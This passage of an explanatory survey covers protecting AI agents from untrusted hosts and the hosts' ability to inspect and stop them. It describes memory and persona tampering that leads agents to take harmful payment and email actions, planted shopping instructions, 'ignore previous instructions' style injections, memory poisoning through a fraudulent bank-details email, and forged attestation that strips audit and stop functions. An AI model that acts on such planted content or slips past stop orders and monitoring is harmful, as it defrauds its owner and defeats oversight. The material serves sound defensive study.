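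Wang and colleagues' experiment is closer to the consultant's situation because it used a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. With its files intact, the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation in 24.6 per cent of cases, averaged over four models. The average rose to 74.4 per cent when they corrupted its learned facts and to 64.3 per cent when they corrupted its persona and rules. These two figures include attempts in which the agent refused to save the bad information, an obstacle a host doesn't face. When they made sure the false facts were already in memory, the rate ranged from 60.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 89.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

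Researchers tried instructing the agent to get its owner's approval before changing its own files. This cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87 to 5 per cent, but also blocked most legitimate updates. The instruction would not protect against a malicious host, because the host can change the files without involving the agent.

### Local and remote stopping

An honest host needs nearly all of these powers too. It has to read a misbehaving assistant's memory and see what the assistant has been doing, and it may have to correct the assistant by editing the same files that a malicious host would edit. The local program in Ke's design, which assembles everything the model sees, is an ordinary process that an administrator can pause, restrict or kill with standard system commands. Any protection that keeps out a malicious host may therefore also keep out an honest one trying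 to deal with a dangerous agent.

The host's power over an agent mostly makes the agent easier to halt. Farmer and colleagues listed forcing a host to run an agent to completion as impossible. This is a defect for someone sending out a shopping agent, but it also means that the rental company can stop the consultant's assistant without cooperation from either the assistant or the consultant.

The consultant has no such power over the company. Her stop order is a message to a machine that the company controls. A malicious host could discard the order, end the process and start another from a copy, or freeze the assistant and resume it next week. In each case, the host can report that the assistant has stopped.

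She has few ways to check that report. Cryptography can confirm that the reply came from the company's server, but not that it is true. A monitoring program on the server would run under the company's control, and as Farmer and colleagues pointed out, somebody could have tampered with that program too. A second program to check the first would have the same problem. She could send test agents whose correct results she knows in advance. This might expose careless cheating, but a careful company would cheat only in the rare cases that matter.

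Better evidence has to come from systems the host does not control. If her email provider's records show that the assistant's login sent a message an hour after the company reported a stop, she knows something is still using that login. If the records show no activity after the reported stop, the assistant may have ended, or a copy may remain on the company's disk, where it could be restarted at any time.

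## Hiding an agent from its host

The rental company can read the consultant's notes about her clients because its server has to read them to run her assistant. Encrypting the server's disk would not solve this, since the server would then need the key. Researchers have tried transforming the agent's program so that a host can run it without understanding it, and building a protected area into the processor that even the machine's owner cannot open. Either approach also prevents an honest host from inspecting the agent when it has a good reason to.

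### Computing with encrypted functions

In the late 1990s, people generally believed that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep a program private from the machine running it. *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Sander and Tschudin, 1998) challenged this belief with a purely mathematical method. Claessens and colleagues describe the method as an exchange between Alice, who has a secret function f, and Bob, the untrusted host, who has an input x. Alice encrypts f and sends it to Bob, who applies the encrypted function to x and returns an encrypted result that only Alice can decrypt.

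Suppose the secret function is f(x) = 3x + 2 and the host's input is 5. Alice uses an additively homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets anyone combine the encryptions of two numbers into an encryption of their sum without having the key. If E(3) stands for an encryption of 3, the calculation goes like this:

1. Alice's agent carries E(3) and E(2) to the host, with instructions to multiply the first by the input and add the second.
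2. The host adds up five copies of E(3) under encryption, which gives E(15).
3. The host adds E(2), which gives E(17), and sends this to Alice.
4. Alice decrypts it and gets 17.

A toy version of a scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999 shows what the host would see. In this scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside them, and every result is a remainder after division by 1,225. One possible encryption of 3 is 683, and one possible encryption of 2 is 222. The host calculates 683⁵ × 222 and gets a remainder of 346, which Alice's key turns back into 17. Each encryption includes a random number, so 3 has many possible encryptions, and the host cannot find it by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches. (Anyone could break this version by hand. A real one would replace 1,225 with a number hundreds of digits long.)

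The host has access to its own input and to the form of the formula, ax + b, but not to the values of a, b or the result.

*A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) named three obstacles to using this method for real agents: it handled only polynomials and ratios of polynomials, it did not allow an agent to give an untrusted host an unencrypted answer, and nobody had implemented it, so its speed was unknown. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry removed the first obstacle with fully homomorphic encryption, which can in principle carry out any calculation on encrypted data. But it is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications for each word it writes even without encryption.

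Algesheimer and colleagues (2001), in *Cryptographic Security for Mobile Code*, pointed out that the method works only if the host learns nothing about the result. Faster computers would not remove this restriction. If the host in the example could see the decrypted results, it could run the function at x = 0 to get 2 and at x = 1 to get 5, and so learn both coefficients. The consultant's assistant, however, has to send readable emails and give the server readable commands. If its output were encrypted, she would have to decrypt each message before it could go out, and the assistant could no longer work while she was asleep.

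Algesheimer and colleagues proposed an independent online service that performs some of the agent's steps without learning anything about the encrypted computation. The agent would call on the service each time it moved to another host. This would also give the operator a way to stop the agent, which could not continue if the service refused its requests.

Hiding a signing key is not enough if the host can make the hidden function sign anything it likes. Sander and Tschudin therefore introduced "undetachable signatures", in which the host cannot separate the act of signing from the owner's conditions. Claessens and colleagues describe a later version based on RSA, a standard signature scheme. The owner computes h, a hash of her identity and her conditions, such as "a flight to Rome for under $300". She signs it with her private key d, which gives k = h^d mod n (the remainder after dividing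 h^d by a public number n). The agent carries h and k but not d. The host turns its bid into a number x and computes h^x and k^x, both mod n. Since (h^d)^x equals (h^x)^d, the second number is a valid signature on the first. The host can complete a sale this way, but every signature it produces is tied to the owner's conditions, so a ticket sold for $900 would visibly break them.

They also suggest splitting the signing secret among several agents on different hosts. If signing requires any three of five agents, one dishonest host gets only a useless fragment. Splitting the secret also makes the group easier to disable, since stopping any three agents leaves two that cannot sign, provided no host has kept a copy of its fragment.

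When an agent's functions are encrypted, only its owner can oversee it, because she has the only key and can inspect every result that comes back. An investigator with full access to the host could read the inputs, but would need the owner's help to learn what the agent was calculating.

### Code that is hard to read for a while

In 1998, Fritz Hohl, at the University of Stuttgart, proposed a more modest goal, which he called time-limited black box protection. Before sending out an agent, its owner would convert it into a program that did the same work but was hard to understand and had an expiry date. A determined analyst could eventually understand it, but by then the agent and the data it carried would be invalid, and other hosts would refuse to deal with it.

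Claessens and colleagues noted that this suits short-lived secrets. The consultant could give her assistant a payment code that expires in an hour, and it would not matter if the rental company extracted it the next day. But her notes about her clients will be sensitive for years.

In his 2000 paper, Hohl admitted that he did not know whether any obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of code) was hard enough to undo, or whether anyone could calculate a safe expiry date. He was sure only that the scrambled agent would be much larger. The date looks even harder to calculate now, because Hohl assumed that a person would have to untangle the program, and an attacker today can give the job to a language model.

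The expiry date is useful for oversight because it stops the agent from doing business even if the host does nothing, as long as the services the agent deals with check the date against their own clocks. Until that date, however, the scrambling makes it harder for an honest host to find out what a suspicious agent is about to do. The host could ask the owner for the original program, but would have to take the owner's word that it matches the scrambled version.

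Claessens and colleagues also describe agents that carry encrypted code and derive the key from data found only on certain hosts. The original purpose was to keep an agent from running on a malicious host. An inspector on any other machine could not read the code, although a dishonest host could sometimes unlock it by supplying false data.

### What obfuscation can and cannot guarantee

Hohl wanted obfuscation that would hold for a limited time. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues examined whether it could hold permanently, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. They defined an obfuscator as a program O that turns any program P into a program O(P) that behaves the same way but is unreadable. In the strongest sense they gave "unreadable", O(P) must be a virtual black box, which means a simulator that can only feed inputs to P and see the outputs must be able to efficiently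 work out anything an attacker can efficiently work out from the code of O(P). More exactly, for every efficient attacker that answers a yes-or-no question about P, there must be an efficient simulator that answers yes with the same probability, except for a negligible difference.

They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. A simplified version of the argument uses two secret numbers, α and β, and two programs. The first program, C, outputs β if its input is α, and otherwise outputs 0. The second, D, takes another program as its input, runs it on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the answer is β. Someone who can only try inputs will practically never hit on α, and so cannot distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code of C, however badly scrambled, can feed that code to D and get a 1. Having the code therefore reveals something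 that merely using the programs does not. (The full proof combines C and D into a single program.)

The theorem rules out a general tool that turns any program into a virtual black box. It does not rule out hiding some individual programs or using weaker kinds of protection, and the programs in its proof are contrived. However, even a perfect black box would not have protected the formula 3x + 2 from a host that can see its results, because the host could work out the formula by trying two inputs.

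The same 2001 paper proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program could compute 3x + 2 and the other x + x + x + 2, padded to the same length. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method for general programs. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build an obfuscator of this kind from well-studied mathematical assumptions.

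This was a major result in cryptography, but its guarantee applies to pairs of equivalent programs. It does not by itself ensure that a key inside a program stays hidden, although cryptographers have designed special programs for which it does. The known constructions are also far too slow to run an ordinary agent program such as OpenClaw, let alone a language model.

Even a fast and perfect obfuscator would leave most of the consultant's assistant exposed. Obfuscation hides how a program works, but the assistant's program is public. The consultant needs to protect her notes and messages, which the assistant saves in files, sends to a model provider and passes to tools on the server. A host could watch the traffic between these parts, or copy the obfuscated program and its state and run it again with different inputs. To prevent all of this with software alone, the operator would have to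 hide the model, memory and tools together while still letting the agent send readable messages to other people. No existing method does that at a usable speed.

Obfuscation also hinders inspection, because there may be no key that unscrambles the program. An investigator can test how the agent behaves or ask the owner for the original. With a homomorphic scheme, the owner can at least decrypt what the agent returns.

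### Protected areas in the processor

The hardware approach is nearly as old. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, an early proposal for tamper-proof hardware, considers several kinds of agent, including a "resident agent" rather like the consultant's. It stays at a service provider and handles its owner's incoming messages, taking into account whether she is in a meeting or on holiday. In 2000, however, Hohl could find no manufacturer of suitable hardware, because no commercial application needed it. Cloud computing later created the demand. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now build trusted execution environments into their server chips, and cloud companies rent them out.

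A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In its most common form today, it holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory. If the consultant rented a server of this kind, she could load her assistant in four steps:

1. Measurement. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. Changing a single character of the software would produce a different hash.
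2. Attestation. She sends the server a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the hash and a public key created inside the protected area. She checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the version she approved. The random number prevents the company from sending her an old report.
3. Key release. She encrypts the key to her assistant's files with the public key from the report, so that only the software in the protected area can recover it.
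4. Sealing. Whenever the assistant saves something to disk, the software in the protected area encrypts it first. The company then stores files that it cannot read.

Software can seal an agent's state with a key that exists only on one chip, so a copy of the files is useless on another machine. To move such an agent, the old protected area has to verify the new one through attestation and then send it the state over an encrypted connection. Alternatively, the operator can keep the key and release it to each new host after the same checks. The operator can then prevent a stopped agent from resuming by withholding the key, but this doesn't stop a running agent, which already has the key in its memory.

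Attestation identifies the software a server is running but doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. If a malicious web page can trick the approved version of the assistant, a correct attestation report only confirms that the server is running that flawed version.

### Sealed language-model agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that applies these steps to language-model agents. An ordinary protected virtual machine covers only the main processor's memory, but a language model usually runs on a graphics processor. Omega therefore adds an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in its own protected mode and attests it too. Omega also runs the model itself, so no outside model provider sees the agent's prompts. In the consultant's current setup, her assistant could run in a protected area on the rented server, but the provider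 of its model would still have to read every prompt.

A protected virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 on a server, so Omega puts many agents in one virtual machine and isolates them from one another. The agents run at the lowest privilege level. The software that starts them, checks their requests and keeps their records runs at a higher level, where the agents cannot alter it.

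This arrangement lets Omega enforce rules on an agent's actions. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants an instruction that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A user asks the agent for one guitar, and the agent tries to buy two. A rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second, even though the attacker has misled the model. Other rules limit which servers an agent can contact, or require the user's approval before it transfers money.

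Omega also encrypts the agent's long-term memory and attaches a rising counter to each entry. If the cloud company replaced the memory with last week's copy, the counter would not match and Omega would detect the substitution.

In tests with a small Llama model on web tasks such as shopping, Omega took on average 7 per cent longer per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than containers, a lighter form of isolation. It was 5 to 20 per cent faster than a setup that gave each agent its own protected machine. These figures exclude the time taken to measure the software. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse many of these results. The prototype lacked the inner isolation between privilege levels and the full chain of checks at startup. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the isolation would add at most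 0.03 per cent to the running time, but have not yet shown the complete design working.

Omega's agents stay in one place, but *MVVM* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that moves a running agent from one protected area to another. The system compiles agents to WebAssembly, a portable code format, so an agent can pause on a phone and continue on a server with a different kind of processor. Before a move, the source and the destination exchange attestation reports, and each compares the other's measurement with a list of approved versions. The source also checks that the destination has the functions the agent needs. It sends the encrypted state only after these checks succeed. A report is normally valid for five minutes, and the machines renew it if the transfer takes longer.

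Moving a 4 GB workspace took Yang and colleagues about 11 seconds. Saving the state took 2.1 seconds, sending it (compressed to about 900 MB) took 7.2 seconds, and restoring it took 1.8 seconds. Attestation added about 50 milliseconds, and encryption slowed execution by less than 3 per cent. The slowdown from running inside the protected area is less certain. For programs that use the processor heavily, they report running times of 1.08 and 1.87 times normal "with and without" Intel's protection. They probably reversed the order, since protection should not make a program faster. If so, protection raises the running time of these programs from 1.08 to 1.87 times normal.

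To keep the agent available, MVVM also maintains synchronised replicas in the cloud, on nearby servers and on the user's device. When Yang and colleagues cut the network connection, a local replica took over within 200 milliseconds. Someone who disconnected the cloud server to halt the agent would find it still running elsewhere, and could not read its memory there either.

### The attacks of 2025

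Both systems depend on the hardware working as intended. Omega excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Yang and colleagues allow for an attacker with physical access to the machine, but assume that the attacker cannot defeat the processor's memory encryption. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that defeat this encryption on widely used server chips.

Battering RAM and WireTap affected machines with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD processors, and WireTap extracted a key that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. TEE.fail followed a few weeks later and affected machines with DDR5 memory, including those with the latest Intel and AMD protections. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used it to extract cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems. According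 to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. With such keys, the researchers could run AI software on Nvidia graphics processors outside any protected area and still pass Nvidia's attestation check.

Secrecy and attestation therefore both failed, and the loss of attestation does more damage. If the consultant's server passes the check but isn't protecting anything, she will release her key to it herself. An attacker can use a key stolen from one trusted machine to sign a false report about the software on another, so he doesn't have to break into the server she is renting. She could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific machines whose location and custodian she has verified, but she would then be trusting the custodian again.

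The attacks require access to the hardware, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. The cloud company already has both, while a burglar or another customer would find them difficult to get. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as cheap, simple and achievable in three minutes, and the blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. Trusted execution environments are therefore weakest against a dishonest host, the party an operator most needs protection from.

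Intel and AMD published advisories in response, SecurityWeek reported. Neither company intends to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both say these products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access to the machine. This is consistent with their documentation, but it means that the assurance "the host cannot see your data" only covers what the host can do with software alone.

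Some attacks have needed only software. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of failures includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that, without physical access, defeated AMD's protection against tampering. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors checked updates to their own internal code, which could have let an attacker load a malicious update. Chipmakers can often fix flaws like these with an update, but a weakness in how the processor encrypts memory may require new hardware.

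### Inspecting and stopping a sealed agent

Suppose the protection holds, and a client complains to the rental company that the consultant's assistant keeps sending threatening invoices. A technician could open the assistant's notes and message history on an ordinary server, but would find encrypted memory and files on a protected one. The company could see which servers the assistant contacts and how much data it sends, but not what it writes.

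The company could still shut the machine down, though this might destroy the evidence. While an agent works on a task, Omega keeps its short-term memory only in protected memory, and Omega writes log entries in batches. So an abrupt shutdown could erase the record of what the agent was doing at the time, and perhaps the log entries for its most recent actions.

An operator can preserve access by keeping a copy of the key. The consultant could then decrypt a copy of her assistant's files on her laptop and investigate the complaint herself. But thieves could steal her copy of the key, and the investigation would depend on her cooperation, which is a problem if she told the assistant to send the threats. If only the agent held the key, even she could not decrypt the files.

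The approved software can instead include an audit function and a stop function. Anyone with the source code can confirm that the running version has these functions by computing the code's hash and comparing it with the attestation report. A host could protect itself by refusing to run any sealed agent unless its measured code provides a log to a named inspector and stops the agent on receiving a signed order. The host would then know that somebody can inspect the agent, even though the host cannot. The host could also restrict the agent from outside. MVVM, for example, gives an agent access only to the files and network connections the host has granted.

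Omega provides much of the audit function by logging when agents start and end, their calls to models and tools, and every decision to allow or block an action. Users receive the relevant part of the log with each result, and Bodea and colleagues suggest that regulators could check it on demand. The stop function is less developed. Omega has an internal command for deleting an agent, but the paper's list of user functions covers only submitting a task, requesting an attestation report and collecting the result. That may be enough for agents that exit after finishing a task, but the operator of an assistant that runs for months would need a way to end it.

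A built-in stop function also has to receive the stop order, and a dishonest host can still discard it. The agent could stop itself if it doesn't hear from the operator for a set time, provided it has a clock that the host cannot control.

Sealing also prevents the host from correcting an agent by editing its files. This blocks the kind of memory tampering that misled agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but it also stops an honest administrator from removing a dangerous instruction. If the operator changes the agent's code, its measurement changes too. The new version then cannot open the old memory until whoever controls the key approves it, so urgent corrections depend on reaching that person.

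All these safeguards fail if the host can forge attestation reports. A host with a stolen attestation key could remove the audit and shutdown functions from the agent's software and still present the hash of the approved version. It could also produce a false log.

None of these hardware or software methods can force a host to run an agent. Hohl listed refusal to execute among the attacks that seem impossible to prevent. Bodea and colleagues exclude it from their threat model, and their computer-checked proof of Omega's attestation protocol does not cover availability, because an attacker who controls the network can always drop every message. So an honest host can still stop a sealed agent by cutting the power.

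Trusted hardware can also give the consultant better evidence than the company's word that the assistant has stopped. Omega's log records when an agent terminates, and she can verify that the log came from a genuine Omega system. If the hardware is sound, a termination record shows that this instance ended, but other instances could still be running. The log gets no termination record if the host cuts the power or freezes the virtual machine with the keys still in memory. Without a record, she has to assume that the assistant could run again.

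## Checking whether an agent's state has been changed

Suppose the consultant's server has no trusted hardware, and after a month she moves her assistant back to her laptop. The assistant has learned things in that month, so its files should differ from the ones she sent. She has to work out which changes came from its work and which, if any, the rental company made. A host that receives an agent from a stranger has a similar problem, and must also consider that somebody may have altered the agent to attack the host.

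### Signed code and state appraisal

The author's signature reveals changes to an agent's code but not to its state, and an altered state can make an agent with genuine code work against its owner. Farmer and colleagues gave the example of an agent that looks for intruders on an organisation's computers. A trusted machine sends it to a suspect machine, where it lists the running programs and takes the list home. An intruder on the suspect machine swaps the two machines' addresses in the agent's state, resets the agent to the start of its program and sends it back. The agent then lists the programs on the trusted machine and delivers that list to the intruder.

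Farmer and colleagues called their remedy state appraisal. The agent's author writes a test of the state and ships it under the same signature as the code, so no host along the way can alter the test unnoticed. The receiving host runs the test before it starts the agent, and grants permissions only if the state passes. In the example, the test could require the reporting address to be the trusted machine's, and the altered agent would fail.

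State appraisal requires running a short program once at each host the agent visits. It relies on the receiving host to run the test honestly. The host has good reason to do so if the altered agent might attack it, but less reason if the alteration harms only the agent's owner.

The test can only find states that look wrong. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) describes an agent that collects prices, keeps the lowest and discards the rest. A host can change the prices without being detected, because without the discarded ones nothing in the final state is inconsistent. The consultant would have the same problem. She could require that only her own accounts can give the assistant orders and that its spending limit is still $500. But a month of ordinary work might also produce a note that a client has changed banks, and no rule written in advance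 can tell a real note from a forged one.

### Chained results

An agent that gathers results can have each host sign its own result and tie it to the earlier ones. Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, proposed a family of such methods. Suen (2003), in *Mobile Agent Protection with Data Encapsulation and Execution Tracing*, gives the formula for one of them:

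Oᵢ = SIGᵢ(ENC₀(oᵢ, rᵢ), Hᵢ), where Hᵢ = h(Oᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁)

Here oᵢ is the result from host i, and rᵢ is a random number. ENC₀ encrypts them so that only the home host can read them. Hᵢ is a hash of the previous host's whole entry together with the next host's identity, Pᵢ₊₁. SIGᵢ is host i's signature on all of this. The home host starts the chain with a dummy entry, O₀, whose hash combines a secret random number with the first host's identity.

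Suppose the consultant sends an agent to airlines A, B and C, and they quote $300, $250 and $340. The agent returns with four entries:

| Entry | Signed by | Encrypted contents | Hash in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| O₀ | Consultant | Dummy offer, r₀ | h(r₀, A) |
| O₁ | A | $300, r₁ | h(O₀, B) |
| O₂ | B | $250, r₂ | h(O₁, C) |
| O₃ | C | $340, r₃ | h(O₂, home) |

The consultant checks each signature and recomputes each hash. If C had altered B's entry, B's signature would no longer match. If C had deleted B's entry, C's entry would directly follow A's, and the consultant would see that B's was missing because A's hash was made with B's identity. B also cannot change its own fare afterwards without being detected. It could sign a new entry, but that entry would not match the hash in C's entry, which was made from the old one.

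However, A and C can remove B's $250 fare if they work together. A signs a new entry with the same $300 fare and the hash h(O₀, C), as if the agent had gone straight from A to C. C then signs a new entry that follows from A's. Every signature and hash is now correct, so the consultant sees no sign that the agent visited B and books with A.

*Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, by Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, describes the same weakness in another of Karjoth and colleagues' methods and notes that a single host can exploit it if the agent visits twice. Al-Jaljouli (2004), in *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents*, explains that the host saves the agent's state on the first visit and restores it on the second, which erases everything the agent collected in between. Al-Jaljouli proposes that the agent ask each host to clear its memory before the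 agent leaves. However, a dishonest host can ignore the request, and the agent cannot detect a copy that the host has made elsewhere.

Suen describes an attack that needs neither an accomplice nor a second visit. In its simplest form, C sends its own agent to A, carrying the consultant's O₀ and listing C as the next stop. A answers honestly and signs the entry C needs. One defence is to tie every result to the signed code of the agent that requested it, so that A's answer to C's agent would not fit into the consultant's chain.

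Zhou and colleagues require each host to have its entry countersigned by the previous host, which signs only once. In the example, the host before A is the consultant's laptop, which has already signed the entry with B as the next stop and so would not sign another with C. Further along the route, the previous host is another airline, which might also collude. The method therefore withstands two colluding hosts but not always three, although Zhou and colleagues say it can be extended. It also requires the previous host to be online when the agent arrives at the next one. For the first stop, the previous host is the consultant's laptop, which she may have wanted to switch off.

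### Repeating the agent's work

A signed result shows which host supplied it, but that host may have run the agent's program incorrectly. Running the program again is one way to check.

In the late 1990s Giovanni Vigna proposed that each host should keep an execution trace, a record of everything the agent received from outside while it was there. Hohl illustrates this with a five-line program that reads a number x, sets y = x + z and m = y + 1, reads another number k, and adds k to m. The trace needs only the two numbers from outside, say x = 5 and k = 2, because anyone with the program can work out the rest. If the agent arrived with z = 3, the correct final value of m is 11.

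The host signs a hash of the trace and a hash of the agent's final state, and keeps the trace itself. If the operator later suspects fraud, she asks for the trace, checks it against the signed hash and runs the program again with the recorded inputs. If the host had reported m = 20, the rerun would give 11, and she could prove the difference with the host's signature.

Tracing takes little work as long as nobody is suspicious, since the hosts only have to exchange a few signatures. A check takes much more, because the operator has to collect the traces and repeat the agent's work from the first host onwards. Suen remarks that an operator who is often suspicious might as well have run the agent herself. In the version Suen describes, the hosts also send signed receipts to a trusted third party, and the check depends on that party staying honest and available. According to Hohl, traces can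 expose cheating even if all but one of the hosts are malicious. But the operator finds out only after the agent returns, by which time it may already have spent her money.

Hohl designed a protocol to catch the fraud sooner. Each host sends the agent's starting state, final state and inputs to the next host, which repeats the work before continuing. This gives the reference state, the state that an honest host would have produced. If it differs from the final state that arrived, the agent stops and its owner receives the evidence.

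Hohl timed this with test agents that visited three hosts, and their trips took between 1.3 and 2.2 times as long as without protection. Agents that did a lot of calculation slowed down the least. Hohl treated the first and last hosts as trusted, so only the middle host's work had to be repeated. He expected the overhead roughly to double where one untrusted host follows another.

The protocol requires at least one of any two neighbouring hosts to be honest, since a colluding host will approve its neighbour's false result. It also lets each host see all the data that the previous one gave the agent, which is a problem when the two are competitors, such as rival airlines.

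Other hosts can repeat a step to check the resulting state. If one host does the work and two others check it, a false state will go unnoticed only if all three are dishonest. When the reported states differ, the operator knows something is wrong but still has to find out which host is right. In a system designed by Yaron Minsky and colleagues in 1996, several hosts run each step in parallel, and the agent continues with the most common result. The system needs three honest hosts to be sure of outvoting two dishonest ones. *A Security Framework for a Mobile Agent System* (Bryce, 2000) also combined replication and voting with encryption so that an agent's task could survive attacks by hosts.

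Each extra host has to receive and run the whole agent, but Hohl thought the greater problem was finding independent hosts. The hosts all need the same data, and companies rarely give their data to rivals. If one company runs all the hosts, it can corrupt them all. If the hosts use identical software, an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the rest.

None of these methods can detect a host that only reads the agent's data. They also generally don't check what the host tells the agent about the outside world. If the rental company shows the assistant an empty inbox, the trace will record an empty inbox, and repeating the work will give the same result. Hohl also mentions that a host could make one copy of the agent buy something and then send on a different copy with a clean state.

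### Signed and linked memory

Assistants in 2026 carry more memory than a shopping agent, and most of it is in ordinary language. *Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) describes a format for moving this memory between agents built on different models. The format stores the memory as separate entries. One entry might record that a user asked for a financial summary, and another that a company reported revenue of $4.2 billion. Each entry's identifier is a hash of its contents. An entry derived from another also includes the identifier of its "parent".

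The receiving system checks the memory in three stages:

1. It recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the identifier.
2. It checks that every parent exists and that no entry is its own ancestor.
3. It computes one hash for the whole collection and checks the operator's signature on it.

If somebody changes $4.2 billion to $4.8 billion in an entry, the entry no longer matches its identifier. An attacker could recompute that identifier and any others that depend on it, but would need the operator's key to sign the new collection.

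Ravindran's software detected all 1,000 of the changes he made to individual entries and all 500 changes to the links between them. This is good evidence that the software performs the checks, and a working hash function would be unlikely to miss any. In a separate test unrelated to tampering, Ravindran ran 50 tasks with models from 2024 to see whether the transferred memory was useful. Agents with the memory averaged 84 to 88 per cent of the original agent's success rate, compared with 35 per cent for agents without it.

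The consultant's main difficulty is where to keep the signing key. If she keeps it on her laptop, the memories the assistant forms during its month on the server will be unsigned when it returns. If she puts it on the server, the rental company can use it to sign forged memories. *MemLineage* (2026), a related design for signing individual memories, accepts this limitation. The host process holds the keys, and the design works only if they are safe there. So signed memory can protect an agent while it moves between two honest hosts, but not from the host that signs.

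If the consultant kept a copy of the memory she sent, she can still use the identifiers to see which old entries have changed. An entry that comes back with the same identifier is unchanged, and one whose identifier is missing has been removed or altered. She then has to review only the new entries.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the memory is current. None of Ravindran's three stages compares the memory with the latest version, so a host could return last month's memory with its genuine signature and pass them all. This would restore a client's old address, or an instruction the consultant had since withdrawn. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, found that current systems only partly address whether an agent's memory is up to date and where it came from.

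### Authorised succession

Rejecting an outdated state requires a record of which state is current. He and Yu keep this record in a small program they call a Continuity Kernel, which holds the agent's official state and also manages the strict handover between hosts described earlier. Models, tools and even operators can only propose changes to that state, and each proposal has to identify the exact version it would replace.

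Suppose the kernel runs on a machine the consultant trusts and the official state is version 41. If the server proposes a change to version 38, the kernel rejects it as outdated. If the change is to version 41, the kernel checks whether the server has permission. It uses the permissions in force before the change, so a proposal cannot grant itself the authority it needs. The kernel then accepts the proposal as version 42, rejects it, quarantines it, or defers it because required evidence is unavailable. A quarantined proposal stays in storage but does not become part of the agent's official memory.

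This arrangement avoids the signing-key problem because the server never needs authority to approve its own changes. The rental company could still propose a false memory but could not secretly delete an old one from the official state.

He and Yu tried about 8.9 million steps in a computer search of a simplified kernel. The kernel rejected 770,555 proposals based on outdated versions and 395,905 from proposers without permission. These counts depend on how the search generated its cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such proposals would occur in practice.

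The kernel issues a signed receipt for each decision. A receipt can provide four levels of evidence, according to He and Yu. At the lowest level, the receipt has the right form and a valid signature. At the second, the decision is signed with a trusted kernel key. At the third, if the inputs were kept, an inspector can repeat the decision and check whether the result is the same. The strongest evidence is proof that the receipt and its outcome are in permanent storage. This matters because a kernel might sign a receipt just before the database fails to save the change.

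Questioning the agent cannot replace these records. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) proves that an agent can pass a behavioural test of identity even though nobody authorised it to take over. The proof removes only the authorisation and leaves the agent's memory and way of answering unchanged, so its answers stay the same.

The kernel protects only the state it controls. He and Yu exclude prompts, temporary copies and data held by tools, all of which the server can change. The rental company could fetch the correct version 42 and then show the model something else. *Memory Projection Records* (2026), a draft internet standard, addresses part of this gap. Verifying a memory does not show which memories a program selected for a request, in what order, or with what text around them, so the draft proposes a signed record of exactly what the program sent. If the rental company runs that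 program, though, the consultant would need to compare the record with one from the model provider.

### Genuine memories that are false or harmful

A signature on a memory shows which key signed it. He and Yu state that cryptography cannot make a memory true, and that a policy may approve a false one. Suppose a fraudster posing as a client emails the assistant new bank details, and the assistant saves them to memory. The assistant wrote that note and nobody has altered it since, but the next invoice payment goes to the fraudster. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this kind of attack as far more dangerous than a trick that works only once, because one bad entry in memory can influence an agent across sessions.

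Filters that look for suspicious wording are unlikely to help. In a test, Ravindran's format blocked all 200 pieces of text designed to make a model obey them, for instance by telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but a wrong account number contains no instruction for a filter to detect. Pan and colleagues' experiments also showed that a misleading selection of genuine memories can change an agent's decisions.

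A more promising approach is to limit what a memory can authorise based on its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools that does this. The platform labels each memory with its source, and the agent cannot change the label by rewriting or summarising the text. When the agent attempts a risky action, the gate looks up the memories that support it and applies the trust level of the least trusted one. The bank details came from an outside email, so the consultant would have to confirm them before the agent could make a payment, however reasonable the note looked.

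*PerMIT* (2026) uses similar labels to distinguish what the user typed, what she confirmed, what the agent composed and what came from an untrusted source. It keeps untrusted text out of the memory that the agent reads, and backs its main guarantees with computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover where information came from but not the agent's reasoning, and they don't rule out the same words reaching the agent from a permitted source.

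Both designs assume that the platform maintains the labels honestly. They would help the consultant against the fraudster, but the rental company could relabel the fraudster's email as something the consultant had typed.

### Repeating the work of a language model

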